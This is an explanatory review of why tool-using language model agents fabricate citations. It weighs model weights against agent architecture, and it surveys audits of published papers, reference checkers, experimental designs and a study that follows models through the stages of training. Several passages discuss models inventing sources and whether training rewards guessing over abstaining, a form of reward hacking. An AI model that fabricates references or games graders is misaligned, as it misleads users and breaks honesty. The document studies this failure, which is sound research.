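# Causes of fabricated citations in tool-using language model agents: the model or the architecture

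## What is a fabricated citation, and where in an agent can it arise?

A fabricated citation refers to a source that never existed, such as a made-up court case or web address. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are well known for producing them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney who had filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Many chatbots can now search the web and read pages before they answer. A system that runs tools like these in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result, is a tool-using agent.

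Agents with access to real sources still invent some citations, although that access may prevent most of them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran newer models from the same companies on a fixed set of prompts. In both settings, about 1–2% of the web addresses in the answers had probably never existed.

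Fabricated citations have two main possible causes, the model and the architecture. The model is the trained weights, including the knowledge and habits they acquired in training. The architecture is everything outside the weights that a designer sets: the tools the model may use, how retrieval works, the required answer format, the program that runs the agent's loop, and the standing instructions (the system prompt). The distinction matters because a designer can fix a fault in the architecture without changing the model, while a fault in the weights calls for different training.

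### Four faults that look alike

Suppose this invented paper were real: Lindqvist and Moreau, "Reaction Times in Night-Shift Nurses", *Journal of Shift Medicine*, 2019. If an agent gives the year as 2018, that is a metadata error, and a reader can still find the paper by searching for its title. If the agent links to a copy that a hospital has since removed from its website, the link is stale. If it cites the paper for the claim that night shifts double the rate of dosing errors, the source is real but the citation is unsupported, because Lindqvist and Moreau only measured reaction times. The citation is fabricated only if the agent cites a paper that nobody wrote, such as Lindqvist and Moreau, "Dosing Errors in Night-Shift Nurses", 2021.

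Fabricated citations in published papers often look like that one. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 60% of 30 checked references did not exist, although each fitted the paper's narrow topic and bore the names of real urologists. Samar Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a taxonomy of 100 fabricated citations from a leading machine-learning conference, also includes crude cases, such as an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an invalid identifier. The cases that are harder to detect mix real elements, such as a long list of names that a specialist would recognise, with invented ones.

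Researchers disagree about when a metadata error counts as a fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies some other real work, but concedes that readers may find this distinction arbitrary. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, classed a reference as hallucinated because it had a real title and the correct venue but not one correct author. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, would probably count the same reference as genuine, because they look only for titles that do not exist. By contrast, Yuan, Shi and colleagues' *CiteAudit* (2026) treats a wrong venue, or a year too far off for a preprint to explain, as a metadata-level hallucination. *Zero-Cost Detection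 of Fabricated Citations* (2026) has the widest definition, which includes real papers that fail to support the claim as the third level of a "Fabrication Severity Stack".

Two studies can report different fabrication rates for the same list of references if one counts only sources that never existed and the other also counts real sources that do not support the claim. The narrower definition has the advantage that a look-up can at least begin to test it. Somebody has to read the source to catch an unsupported citation, because a look-up only confirms that the source exists.

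### The path of a citation through an agent

The model takes in text and continues it, a fragment of a word at a time. It cannot open a web page, so a second program, the harness, runs searches and fetches pages for it. Suppose a user asks whether night shifts slow nurses down, and wants sources. The harness combines the question with the system prompt and a description of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model as its context, the text the model works from. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that gives the name of the search tool and a query such as "night shift nurses reaction time". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. From this longer text, the model may write another query, request one of the pages in full, or write the answer. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, the median number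 of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok.

In the simplest design, the model writes the reference list as free text, like the rest of its output. It generates a title copied from a search result in the same way as a title composed from memory, and a reader cannot distinguish them from the text alone.

The citation of the Lindqvist and Moreau paper can go wrong at at least six points on this path. The designer or the user may have switched search off, so the model has only its training to draw on, and it may have learned the two surnames and the general subject but not the exact title. Search may be available, but the model answers without using it. Or the model calls search and the call times out or returns an empty page. In all three cases the model should abstain and say plainly that it found no source, but it may instead cite the 2021 paper on dosing errors.

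The other three can happen after a successful search. If the results list Lindqvist and Moreau on one line and somebody else's study of dosing errors on the next, the model can misread them and attach Lindqvist and Moreau's names to the other study's title. Or the model reads the right paper but guesses its web address from the journal's usual format, and the address leads nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, note that commercial systems may produce addresses from memory in this way, and they find invented addresses even in agents built for long research reports. Amani and colleagues report that under 1% to 5% of cited addresses, depending on the platform, were absent from the search results. In the last case, the agent finds a real review article that already cites the invented 2021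 dosing paper, and copies the reference exactly.

At nearly every one of these points the designer controls something and the model's behaviour settles the rest:

| Where it goes wrong | What the architecture sets | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No search allowed | Whether the tool exists at all | Abstaining, or writing a reference from memory |
| No call made | Instructions on when to search; whether the harness forces a search | Writing a call or going straight to the answer |
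| Call fails | Reliability of the tool, error messages, retries | Reporting the failure or filling the gap |
| Result misread | How much text enters the context, and in what layout | The reading |
| Address retyped from memory | Whether the answer is free text or a choice among retrieved records | The string it writes |
| Retrieved page contains a fake | Which index the tool searches; whether code checks references afterwards | Following the reference up, or copying it |

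Amani and colleagues provide a direct measurement for the second row. They gave 1,000 identical prompts to several OpenAI models and swapped the instructions that tell each one when to search, which they took from published copies of the companies' system prompts. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts and GPT-5.3-chat on 140. Under GPT-5.3-chat's more restrictive instructions, o4-mini dropped to 478. In the reverse swap, GPT-5.3-chat rose only to 169. The instructions clearly had an effect, but most of the gap was due to the model, since it remained when both models had the same instructions. The study counted searches, though, and a model that searches less does not necessarily fabricate more, since it may be skipping search on questions that need no sources.

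The table leaves out the user, whose prompt can also affect fabrication. Naboulsi ran twelve open-weights models without any search tool and changed only the prompt. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the others had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models and lowered it in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Because asking for citations may also encourage longer answers, Naboulsi added a prompt that asked only for length. The request for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than the length-only prompt did (12.6 in the analysis as originally registered).

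Each comparison used the same weights, so the wording of a question can change the fabrication rate by itself. In an agent, the same pressure could come from a user who demands ten sources when the search has returned six. If the designer writes that demand into the system prompt, it counts as part of the architecture.

### How to check that a source exists

Checkers usually look up scholarly work in Crossref, where publishers register the permanent identifiers known as DOIs; OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research; or PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. For US court opinions, they can use CourtListener. A checker either looks up the identifier and compares the record with the citation, or searches for the title and accepts a close match. Naboulsi used all four databases to build questions that have no correct citation. He rejected any candidate whose title was within a few characters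 of an existing one, then any that was too close in meaning to the nearest search results. In calibration, the second filter rejected 30 of 30 near-duplicates, but also 3 of 6 pairs of papers that were only related. For his purpose, rejecting too many candidates was safer than keeping one that matched a real work.

When a checker is used to accuse references of being fake, the dangerous mistake is flagging a real one. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through an automatic checker. It flagged seven as especially suspicious, but on inspection all seven were real. Some had no DOI on record, some had different titles for the preprint and the published version, and one had lost a word from its title, so "Cite Unseen" appeared as "Unseen".

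Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on three documents with 71 real references and 33 problematic ones. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references. Three documents are a small test, but at those rates, even the tool with the fewest false alarms would flag about 280 real papers in a list of 1,000 references with four fakes, and catch perhaps two of the fakes. So a failed look-up is a reason to check the reference by hand.

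Web addresses need a different test. Rao and colleagues request each address and, if it does not load, search the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages. They classify the link as stale if the archive has a copy, since the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it has none. They describe the resulting rates as conservative lower bounds, partly because they exclude pages that block automated visitors. But their method also counts a real page as hallucinated if it has vanished and the archive never captured it, which raises the hallucination rate.

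Consistent with this worry, Amani and colleagues, who apply a stricter version of the test, report that some of the addresses they class as hallucinated came from the search results. The model cannot have invented those addresses. It seems more likely that they pointed to dead pages that nobody had archived.

Even an agent that looks up its references will confirm some fake ones if the index it searches lists papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar, which are there only because other papers cite them. Their own procedure accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would accept a fake that several papers had cited. Tay raises the same concern about the open indexes that academic search tools rely on.

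### Two audits of published papers

Two large audits from 2026 indicate the scale of the problem. In a research letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP, they verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven was a false alarm. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the validation did not estimate how many fakes the system missed, and that the audit skipped every reference without a PubMed identifier.

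Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Long before chatbots, some references matched no database because their titles were garbled or their outlets obscure, so the researchers counted only the excess over the pre-2023 failure rate. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 across the four collections.

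The audits disagree widely where they overlap. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with identifiers, which a nonexistent paper is unlikely to have. Zhao and colleagues base their estimate on the excess of unmatched references, so anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would inflate it. The true figure for biomedicine may well lie between the two. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024.

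Neither study establishes what caused the rise. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues name paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as possible sources, along with careless use of AI. They also note that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, which would delay any effect of chatbots on the published record. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence for language models, because fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44). They suggest that the timing may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. Publication delay cannot explain the same late rise on preprint servers, where papers appear within days, but researchers may have been slow to ask ordinary chatbots for references.

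Both audits count only the invented references left in submitted papers. An author may have deleted nine others before submitting, and the paper doesn't show which model produced the remaining one or whether that model had a search tool.

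## How can an experiment separate the model's part from the architecture's?

Audits of published papers cannot show what caused a fake reference, so researchers have to run agents themselves, changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same.

### Why comparing two products does not work

The easiest comparison is between products already on the market, such as deep research agents, which search and read in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Rao and colleagues report that, on 100 research queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent hallucinated 13.3% of the web addresses it cited, and OpenAI's hallucinated 3.5%. The two products run on different weights, but they probably also differ in their search index, tools, system prompt and method of turning a retrieved page into a citation. The 9.8-point gap combines the effects of the model, the architecture and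 how well each model suits its own architecture, and this comparison can't separate them. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, which would be an architectural cause, but they say they cannot verify this without access to the internal design.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, raises the same objection to studies that compare agents built on different models. ("Scaffold" is another word for the harness.) One agent in the survey gives the model no tools to call and another gives it 35, so a difference in their behaviour could easily come from the tools.

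Checking more references from the same two products would not separate the model's part from the architecture's. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 29,923 agent runs from a public leaderboard with nine benchmarks. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the leaderboard's rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most 0.10. A product comparison can therefore help somebody choose a product while being a very poor guide to the models inside.

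### Changing one thing at a time

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Harness, tools, prompts, questions | The effect of the weights, in this harness |
| One feature of the harness | Weights, the rest of the harness, questions | The effect of that feature, on this model |
| The stage of training | Model family, prompts, questions | The effect of the added training, in this family |
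| Whether a tool call fails | Weights, harness, question, every step before the failure | The effect of the failure on this agent's answer |
| Models and harnesses, in every combination | Questions, number of attempts | Both effects, and how far each depends on the other |

Studies of invented references often vary the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models across four academic fields, repeating every prompt three times. But other things can change along with the model. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), some services did not let the user set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, so the results describe the models as companies deploy them. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle-physics tasks, treats a model's provider as a separate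 factor because two providers may offer a model under the same name but add different system instructions.

The harness may also suit one model better than another. If its code does not recognise one model's tool-call format, that model's searches never run, and any citations it invents instead will look like the model's fault. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept fixed-harness comparisons as valid, but point out that the resulting model ranking holds only for that harness.

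Changing one feature while keeping the weights fixed avoids these problems, provided nothing else changes. A request for citations may also lengthen the answer, which is why Naboulsi needed the length-only prompt as a control. Swapping a whole harness changes many features together. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) isolated some of them by building a small harness for medical tasks with three switches, one of which turns off the summarising of old history. In off-the-shelf harnesses at their normal settings, this summarising took place in only 2–5% of runs, so it could explain very little of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues had to reduce the maximum length of the model's input to bring the feature into use. Similarly, researchers studying citations could wrongly conclude that automatic retries are useless if they tested them in a system whose searches almost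 never fail.

To look for the cause inside the weights, Naboulsi compared versions of the same open-weights models from successive stages of training, from the base model to the final release. Nobody outside the companies can do this with closed commercial models, because their base versions are not public. The comparison shows the overall effect of a training stage, but not which part of that stage was responsible. Naboulsi concedes that proving the training reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward.

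Injecting a fault tests only how a failed search affects the references. The researcher records a run up to the point where the model calls search, then continues it twice, once with the real results and once with a timeout message or an empty page instead. Both continuations share the same history, so any systematic difference in the references comes from the failure. Repeating the test with a second model shows whether the two models react differently to the same failure.

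The design cannot measure how often searches fail in normal use, which also affects the agent's overall rate of fake references. Suppose, hypothetically, that a timeout raises the share of answers with a fake reference from 1% to 31%. If timeouts affect one answer in a hundred, they add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

All of these designs need repeated runs, because an agent can give different results when nothing has changed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks at a temperature of zero, then 13 in a full rerun with the same configuration. Across three models, swapping the scaffold changed the number of tasks solved by at most four, so chance alone produced a difference half that size.

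Agents with search rarely fabricate citations, so an experiment needs a large sample to detect the effect of changing the model or the architecture. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it needs about 2,300 citations in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 2% to 1%. It needs more if the fabricated citations cluster in a few answers.

### An example with two models and two designs

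Suppose models A and B each run in two architectures. In the free design, the model types every web address itself. In the restricted design, it must pick from the records that the search returned, and the few fake citations that remain were already in the search index.

| Share of citations that are fabricated (invented) | Free | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 0.5% |
| Model B | 4% | 0.5% |

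A company moves from model A with the free design to model B with the restricted one, and its fabrication rate falls from 12% to 0.5%. How much of that drop is attributed to the new model depends on which change comes first. If the company changes the model first, the rate falls to 4%, so the model accounts for 8 points and the architecture for the remaining 3.5. If it changes the architecture first, the rate falls straight to 0.5%, so the architecture accounts for all 11.5 points.

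Averaging the two orders gives 4 points to the model and 7.5 to the architecture. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't describe any change the company could make. Replacing A with B saves either 8 points or nothing.

The two orders give different splits because the effect of the architecture depends on the model. Restricting the choice lowers fabrication by 11.5 points with model A and by 3.5 with model B, so the interaction between model and architecture is 8 points.

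The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. The restriction cuts A's rate 24-fold and B's eightfold. If B's restricted rate were 0.17%, there would be no interaction in ratios, although the restriction would still lower A's rate by far more percentage points than B's.

Real interactions can be milder. Amani and colleagues' swap of search instructions, described in the previous section, is also a two-by-two experiment. When each model had its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 494 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat. The model accounts for 465 of those prompts if it changes first, and for 338 if the instructions change first. The difference of 127 prompts is the interaction, but the model explains more than two-thirds of the gap in either order.

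When an experiment varies models and scaffolds independently on a fixed set of tasks, each one's contribution can be read directly from the results only if the interaction between model and scaffold is small, and it often isn't. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, crossed three scaffolds with five models on a benchmark for general assistants and found that the effect of the scaffold varied significantly by model in every slice of the data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this kind of design and claims that its results show each contribution directly.

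### Why "mainly the model" needs a range

With more than two models or harnesses, researchers usually report shares of variance. Wang and colleagues treat each score as the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between the two and a remainder that varies from run to run. To calculate each effect's share, they square the effect, add up the squares over all runs and divide by the total sum of squares.

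In the invented example, the overall average is 4.25%. Model A's average is 2 percentage points above that and model B's is 2 below. The averages for the two designs are 3.75 points either side of it, and the interaction shifts each cell by 2 points. The architecture therefore accounts for 64% of the variance, the model for 18% and the interaction for 18%.

The experiment could keep both models but replace the restricted design with a much weaker one, a line in the system prompt that asks for accurate references. If that line lowered A from 12% to 11% and B from 4% to 3.5%, the model's share would rise from 18% to 99%, even though only the choice of designs to compare had changed.

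The choice of models matters just as much. In one of the task sets in Wang and colleagues' study, the agent must find facts in long patient histories. On these tasks, the variance from changing the harness was 0.64 times the variance from changing the model across all five of their models. Across the three models in their main comparison, it was 1.45 times as large, so leaving out two models reversed which factor mattered more.

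Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and models of comparable ability. They accept that if one model is far more capable than the others, differences between models will matter most, whichever harness is used. So the claim that fabrication is mainly the model's fault can't be judged true or false until somebody specifies which models and designs are being compared. It makes sense for a designer to compare the ones they could actually use.

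### Per citation, per answer, or per answer that cites

The ranking of two agents can also depend on whether researchers count hallucinated addresses per citation or per answer. In Rao and colleagues' test, a preview version of GPT-4o with search hallucinated 8.8% of its addresses, against 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research agent. The deep research agent is clearly better per citation, but it cites about 41 addresses per query and GPT-4o about four, so a report averages roughly 1.4 hallucinated addresses and a GPT-4o answer 0.3. If these were distributed at random, about 77% of the reports and 30% of the GPT-4o answers would contain at least one. Someone who has to check every link before filing a document would probably find fewer hallucinated addresses with GPT-4o.

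The number of fake citations per answer is the product of three quantities: the share of answers that cite anything, the number of citations in those answers, and the share of those citations that are fake. Changing the model or the architecture can affect any of them. In Naboulsi's experiments, for example, asking for citations left the share of answers that cite almost unchanged (66.6%, against 67.7% with a neutral prompt) but raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, which gave more chances for at least one fake. In a larger set of fifteen models, base and post-trained models responded differently to the request, and controlling for the number of citations substantially reduced this difference but did not remove it.

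Models that rarely cite score well on any per-answer measure of fabrication. Only 5.3% of the answers from the base version of OLMo-2, an open-weights model, contained a citation, compared with 76% for the post-trained release. Even if the base model had invented every reference it gave, only 5.3% of its answers would have contained a fake. Naboulsi warns that base models' low rates partly reflect their failure to follow the instruction to cite, and do not show that they are more careful.

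Counting only the answers that cite something can mislead, because the change being tested can alter which answers include citations. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with a citation fell to 31.9%. Those answers may well be to easier questions, in which case comparing only the citing answers under the two prompts would compare different sets of questions. To avoid this, Naboulsi kept the answers without citations in the analysis and counted them as free of fabrication.

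A citation study could also borrow Wang and colleagues' solution, which is to report how often each agent gave an answer and separately compare scores on the questions that every harness answered. They tested five models on two sets of medical tasks. In eight of the ten cases, scores on the shared questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, while answer rates differed by up to 0.54. The harnesses mostly affected whether the agent gave an answer, which a single average would have hidden.

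Citations that nobody can classify raise a similar problem. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models under five prompting conditions. In nearly every combination of model and condition, the automatic check could not classify 36–61% of the citations. A manual check of 35 of these found 16 fake and 4 real, with 15 still unclear. Reclassifying the unresolved citations in those proportions raised the fabrication rates to between 33% and 75% but did not change the direction of any prompt's effect, so the differences between conditions were more reliable than the rates themselves.

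### When can a harness effect be estimated at all?

Running every model in every harness is expensive. Wang and colleagues needed 8,025 runs to test five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, with three repeats each. Most public results cover only some combinations of model and harness, and Hardy and colleagues work out when such incomplete data can still separate the effect of a scaffold from that of a model.

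If model A has run only in scaffold 1 and model B only in scaffold 2, no amount of data can show whether A beats B because of the model or the scaffold. Comparisons of commercial products usually have this problem. If somebody also runs A in scaffold 2, A's two results give the difference between the scaffolds, and the two results in scaffold 2 give the difference between the models. Any set of tests can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each model and each scaffold, and a line between each pair that has been run together. Hardy and colleagues prove that such differences can be identified if the diagram is all in one piece, provided that the model and scaffold effects simply add up.

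That condition fails in the invented example. Suppose nobody had tested model B with the free design. The other three combinations still connect the diagram. The restriction lowers A's rate by 11.5 points, and A and B have the same rate under restriction, so a researcher who assumed that effects add up would predict 12% for B with the free design. The true figure is 4%, so the prediction is 8 points too high, which is exactly the size of the interaction. The researcher could discover this error only by testing the missing combination.

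Estimating how large interactions typically are takes more overlap, including overlap between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues' requirements come down to these:

| What the researcher wants to tell apart | What the data must include |
|---|---|
| A model that does better in general, or only in certain scaffolds | Models in several scaffolds, with some scaffolds in common |
| A scaffold that helps in general, or only on one benchmark | The same scaffold on several benchmarks |
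| A model and scaffold that suit each other in general, or only on one benchmark | The same pairing on several benchmarks |
| A question that is hard for every model, or only for some | Several models' attempts at the same question |
| A question that is hard in every scaffold, or only in some | Attempts at the same question in several scaffolds |

An experiment needs several benchmarks because a scaffold's effect can vary from one benchmark to another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which varied models, scaffolds and safety benchmarks together, the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect. Researchers who test a citation tool only on biomedical questions could easily mistake a benefit specific to those questions for a general one.

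The leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed meets the requirements, although most combinations of its 54 models and 13 scaffolds are missing. Nine models ran on all nine benchmarks, and one scaffold ran on eight. But the data cannot give a precise estimate of the effect of a scaffold that appears on only one benchmark. Few combinations ran more than once, so the data also cannot separate chance from an interaction specific to one model, one scaffold and one question.

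Hardy and colleagues also rule out causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another. Teams submit models to leaderboards selectively, and they may well pick a scaffold that suits their model. In an experiment, the researcher decides which model runs in which scaffold, so if the same model fabricates less in one scaffold than in another over enough runs, the scaffold is the cause.

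## Does training make models invent references?

There are two common explanations for why models invent references. On the capability account, the training data contains too little about a rarely cited work for the model to reproduce its title, so it writes a plausible one. On the incentive account, training rewarded the model more for giving a source than for admitting it had none. If an agent has a capability problem, a working search tool should fix most of it, but a model with the wrong incentives may keep inventing references wherever the architecture allows it.

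### Why a model would guess

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats a language model as a probability distribution over text. A good model gives each continuation roughly the probability that it has in real writing. Suppose a model writing about tired nurses has just produced "Lindqvist and Moreau (2019)" and must continue with a title. If the real title appeared thousands of times in its training data, nearly all of the probability goes to that title. If it appeared once or never, the probability spreads over many plausible titles, almost none of which belong to a real paper. The paper argues that models which predict text well should hallucinate to some extent even under ideal conditions, and gives references to non-existent articles as an example.

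Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that cannot tell false statements from facts will produce some false ones. They think these errors survive later training because of how people grade models. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing a title correctly would average 0.05 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If the benchmark deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.9 points on average, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, and think that adding new tests for hallucination would help less.

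Their argument is compatible with both accounts. Limited knowledge explains why a base model makes errors, and incentives explain why the errors persist through post-training. But the argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how much each contributes to fake references.

### Following models through training

Naboulsi tried to separate the two accounts with an experiment. He wrote 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 about obscure but real ones and 100 about works that do not exist. The well-known academic papers had at least 1,000 citations and the obscure ones between 2 and 49. All the real works dated from before 2023, so they could have been in the models' training data.

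The twelve models came from three families: OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters, and Tülu 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion. Each family has a base model and three later versions. The first post-training stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to teach it to favour the one marked as better. The final release of the Tülu models adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own.

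Each model answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. One prompt was the question alone. The other three each added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three substantial paragraphs.

Naboulsi included obscure works to distinguish a capability problem from an effect of post-training. A model can't recall a paper it has barely seen or one that doesn't exist, so a pure capability problem should look much the same for obscure and nonexistent works. He argued that if post-training rewards fabrication, the increase should be steepest for obscure works, where a citable source exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest. He published this prediction and his analysis plan before running any model.

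For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake reference rose steeply, from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The share also rose for well-known works, at nearly the same rate. With each stage of training, the odds of a fake grew 9% faster for obscure works than for well-known ones, but chance could easily produce that difference (the 95% interval runs from 2% slower to 21% faster). For non-existent works the odds grew more slowly, perhaps because the rate started high and had less room to rise.

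This result was not very informative at first because Naboulsi had run only 12 of the 23 models he had planned, which gave him a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. After seeing it, he added three models from the original list, under a rule he had fixed before collecting their answers. That raised the chance to 83%, and the difference was now slightly reversed, with the odds growing 7% more slowly for obscure works. The overall rise in the obscure group was smaller but still large, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

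The failed prediction is weaker evidence against the incentive account than it might seem. An evaluator who never looks up references will reward a fake reference about a famous case as readily as one about an obscure case, so bad incentives could still produce a rise in all three groups.

The timing of the rise is harder to explain by rewards. Most of it came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models were only imitating examples. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fake reference were 10 times higher after that stage, and 17 times higher both after preference optimisation and in the final release. People may have chosen the example answers partly because they contained sources, so preferences could have had an indirect effect, but there was no reward for the models to exploit during supervised fine-tuning.

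The table pools Naboulsi's counts across all questions and prompts. Its last column is the share of answers with a fake reference divided by the share that cite anything.

| Family | Stage | Answers that cite anything | Answers with a fake | Citing answers with a fake (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| | Preference optimisation | 76.1% | 49.4% | 65% |
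| | Final release | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| | Preference optimisation | 79.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| | Final release | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| | Preference optimisation | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| | Final release | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

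Post-training made answers with citations fourteen times as common in OLMo-2 and more than four times as common in the larger Tülu. In both, the share of these answers that contained a fake citation was almost the same after post-training as before. The share rose only in the smaller Tülu, from 44% to 66%, perhaps partly because its answers with citations came to contain more of them (1.75 on average, up from 1.24).

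Post-training seems mostly to have taught these models to cite. The base models already invented references in about half of the answers where they cited anything. The comparison is rough, because base models cite sources on only a few questions, and those questions may be unusual. Still, it suggests that the claim that training makes models invent references is only partly right, at least for these model families.

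### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

Asking for citations had the largest effect in the study. It raised the estimated share of answers with a fake reference from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The gap between the two effects was similar in all three fields (42.5 to 48.9 percentage points).

The length-only prompt brought the post-trained models to only about 45%. Naboulsi had reason to expect otherwise, because in a pilot on one closed model, the length request had raised the odds of a fake reference more than the citation request had. Before running the main study, he committed to abandoning the citation-specific explanation if the length request came out ahead by five points or more.

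The fall in the base models, which mostly stopped citing under this prompt, nearly disappeared when three more models were added. One of these was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. The share of its answers containing a fake citation rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's, and Naboulsi does not know why. With Qwen included, the average for base models barely changed (from 11.9% to 10.1%), while the rate for post-trained models still rose by about as much as before, from 35.2% to 74.9%. The rise in post-trained models is therefore the more reliable result, since the response of base models seems to vary from model to model.

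The effect of the prompt also depended on the kind of work in question. These are the shares of answers with at least one fake, across all twelve original models:

| Prompt | Well-known works | Obscure works | Non-existent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Asks for at least two citations | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| Prefers uncertainty to a wrong citation | 11% | 8% | 14% |
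| Asks for a long answer | 14% | 30% | 68% |

When the prompt contains only the question, models fabricate more often on harder questions, as the capability account predicts. Adding a request for citations nearly triples fabrication for well-known works, which the models had the best chance of recalling. A likely reason is that a model asked about one famous case may cite it correctly and then invent a second source because the prompt asks for two.

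The capability account alone can't explain the third row. The statement about uncertainty gave the models no new knowledge, yet fabrication about obscure and non-existent works fell by roughly three quarters. The models could therefore often avoid inventing a reference when the prompt allowed it.

### Is there a signal inside the model?

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its internal state differs between references it has learned and references it is making up. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in the final version of the smaller Tülu using probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. He scored each probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen fake reference as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

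A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.947 on statements of that kind but 0.434 on the model's citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on the citations themselves scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. Question difficulty did not account for that score, since a probe based on a measure of difficulty scored only 0.522.

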